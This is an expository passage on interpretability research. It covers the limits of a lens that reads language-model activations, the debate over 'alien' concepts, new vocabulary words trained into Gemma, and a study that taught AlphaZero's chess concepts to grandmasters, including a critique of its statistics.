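The words can also leave out causes of a particular answer. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical information both times, so the lens's list of words for the first question left out part of the reason for the answer.

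Another experiment shows why a single word may fit one layer of a network and not another. Using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced the country's name with a mixture of the two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the mixture changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. For a mixture of France and Spain, the label "France" could therefore be accurate in the later layers but inaccurate in the early ones, where "60% France and 40% Spain" might be a better description.

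Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect. Its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. Those layers might contain nothing the model could put into words, or they might contain something the lens misses. The J-lens also has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so many combinations of words can reproduce the same activations. The researchers choose one by limiting how many words they use. This is a reasonable way to get a readable list, but it doesn't show that the list is the only correct one.

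### Concepts people might never grasp

The descriptions so far have used words that people already know. Those words might not be enough if networks rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could never understand. An unfamiliar concept isn't alien if people could learn it with enough effort or a good explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that alien concepts matter little, and call this the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining these classes to later work, so for now it is hard to say exactly what the principle rules out.

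One argument for optimism compares minds to computers. Any universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds can similarly understand any explanation, given enough time and good tools. But being able to carry out a computation doesn't guarantee understanding it. A patient person with a pencil could carry out every calculation in a language model and still have no idea why it answered "Paris". Optimists would also have to show that people can find and grasp the patterns in those calculations.

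Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a weak version of the principle could measure "most" by the share of variation explained. The J-lens results are a reason to avoid this measure. If 6–7% of the variation in a concept's activations can largely determine what a model reports, an explanation that covered only the rest would score very well but explain little of the report.

It would be hard to show that any particular concept is alien, because people who fail to learn it may have been taught poorly or needed more time. Success does show that a concept is learnable, so an optimist's best evidence would be cases in which people learned something from a machine that no person had known before.

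### New words for a machine's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think researchers will need new words for such concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to agree. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activation matched the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word such as "sentiment_M", as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

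A new word like "sentiment_M" can't be inaccurate if it means whatever the neuron responds to, but it tells us nothing until we have learned which cases it covers. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they recommend choosing concepts just beyond what people already know.

They also consider the objection that existing words are enough, because we can always combine them into a longer description. They agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and clumsy. But they reply that people need short words to think and talk efficiently. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house each time we mentioned one, and we couldn't make words like "houseboat".

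This reply weakens the title's claim that we "can't" understand AI with our existing vocabulary. If the long description and the new word apply to exactly the same things in all possible circumstances, replacing one with the other doesn't make an explanation less accurate. Williamson and the conceptualists would disagree about whether the replacement changes the explanation in some other way, but the argument about "house" is compatible with both views.

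To show how new words could work in practice, Hewitt and colleagues added words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers adjusted only the lists for the new words, so Gemma behaves exactly as before when those words are absent. They trained each word on pairs of responses, one to imitate and one to avoid.

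Two of the words conveyed human concepts to Gemma. One replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length. In tests, Gemma never met the length requirement with the ordinary word, and met it much more often with the new one. The other was used to ask for variety. The researchers had Gemma repeatedly guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would succeed within 10 guesses 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word greatly increased that chance.

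These results show that the words helped people control Gemma, but not that they helped anyone understand it. A third word, "good_M", was meant to convey a concept from Gemma to people instead of the reverse. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write and score several responses to each request, then trained the word on the responses with the highest and lowest scores. When they asked for "extremely good_M" responses, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good_M" responses. They generated 50 responses for each request.

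The gap is fairly small, but when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused to give one and warned against dangerous ingredients. A person asked for a bad recipe would probably write one that tasted bad. Refusals often received the lowest scores, so "good" seems to be an inaccurate label for what Gemma's scores measure.

We still can't read the meaning of "good_M" off the list of numbers that stands for it. We have to use the word, look at what Gemma writes and describe the pattern in words we already have. The experiment also doesn't show that any part of Gemma represents this concept when nobody uses the word, because the numbers were trained only to produce the right kind of response.

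### Teaching a machine's chess concepts

A study of chess taught concepts through examples instead of words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that human players didn't already have.

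They began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered several possible sequences of moves. For each position, they compared the activations along the sequence it chose with those along a worse one. They treated a concept as a direction v in the activation space and looked for the simplest v that met the condition

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse sequences. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They used the sum of the sizes of v's entries as the measure of simplicity.

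The researchers then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the examples taught it something beyond good play in general. They counted a concept as new if activations from AlphaZero's own games reproduced its direction better than activations from human games did.

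Choosing a student that didn't know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those left after the teaching tests. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it provides little evidence about what share they could learn.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

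| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. If eight whole-number gains and two losses add up to 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but less decisive.

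The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts. They call the study a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which justifies a detour that seems to waste time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four new ones afterwards.

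Schut and colleagues had trouble putting this concept into words. They say it involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, often by improving the position of one's own pieces. This would fit a great deal of good chess, so nobody could use it to tell this concept's puzzles from thousands of others. They also warn that any verbal description will make a new concept sound like old ones, because the words already have meanings.

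The grandmaster seems to have learned something from the examples that this description would not convey. A follow-up study could test this by giving one group of strong players the examples, a second the best written description anyone can produce, and a third unrelated puzzles from AlphaZero's games. If the players with the description did no better than those with the unrelated puzzles, the description would have left out what made the concept useful. If they did as well as the players with the examples, any remaining difference between the description and AlphaZero's concept would not have affected the moves they found.
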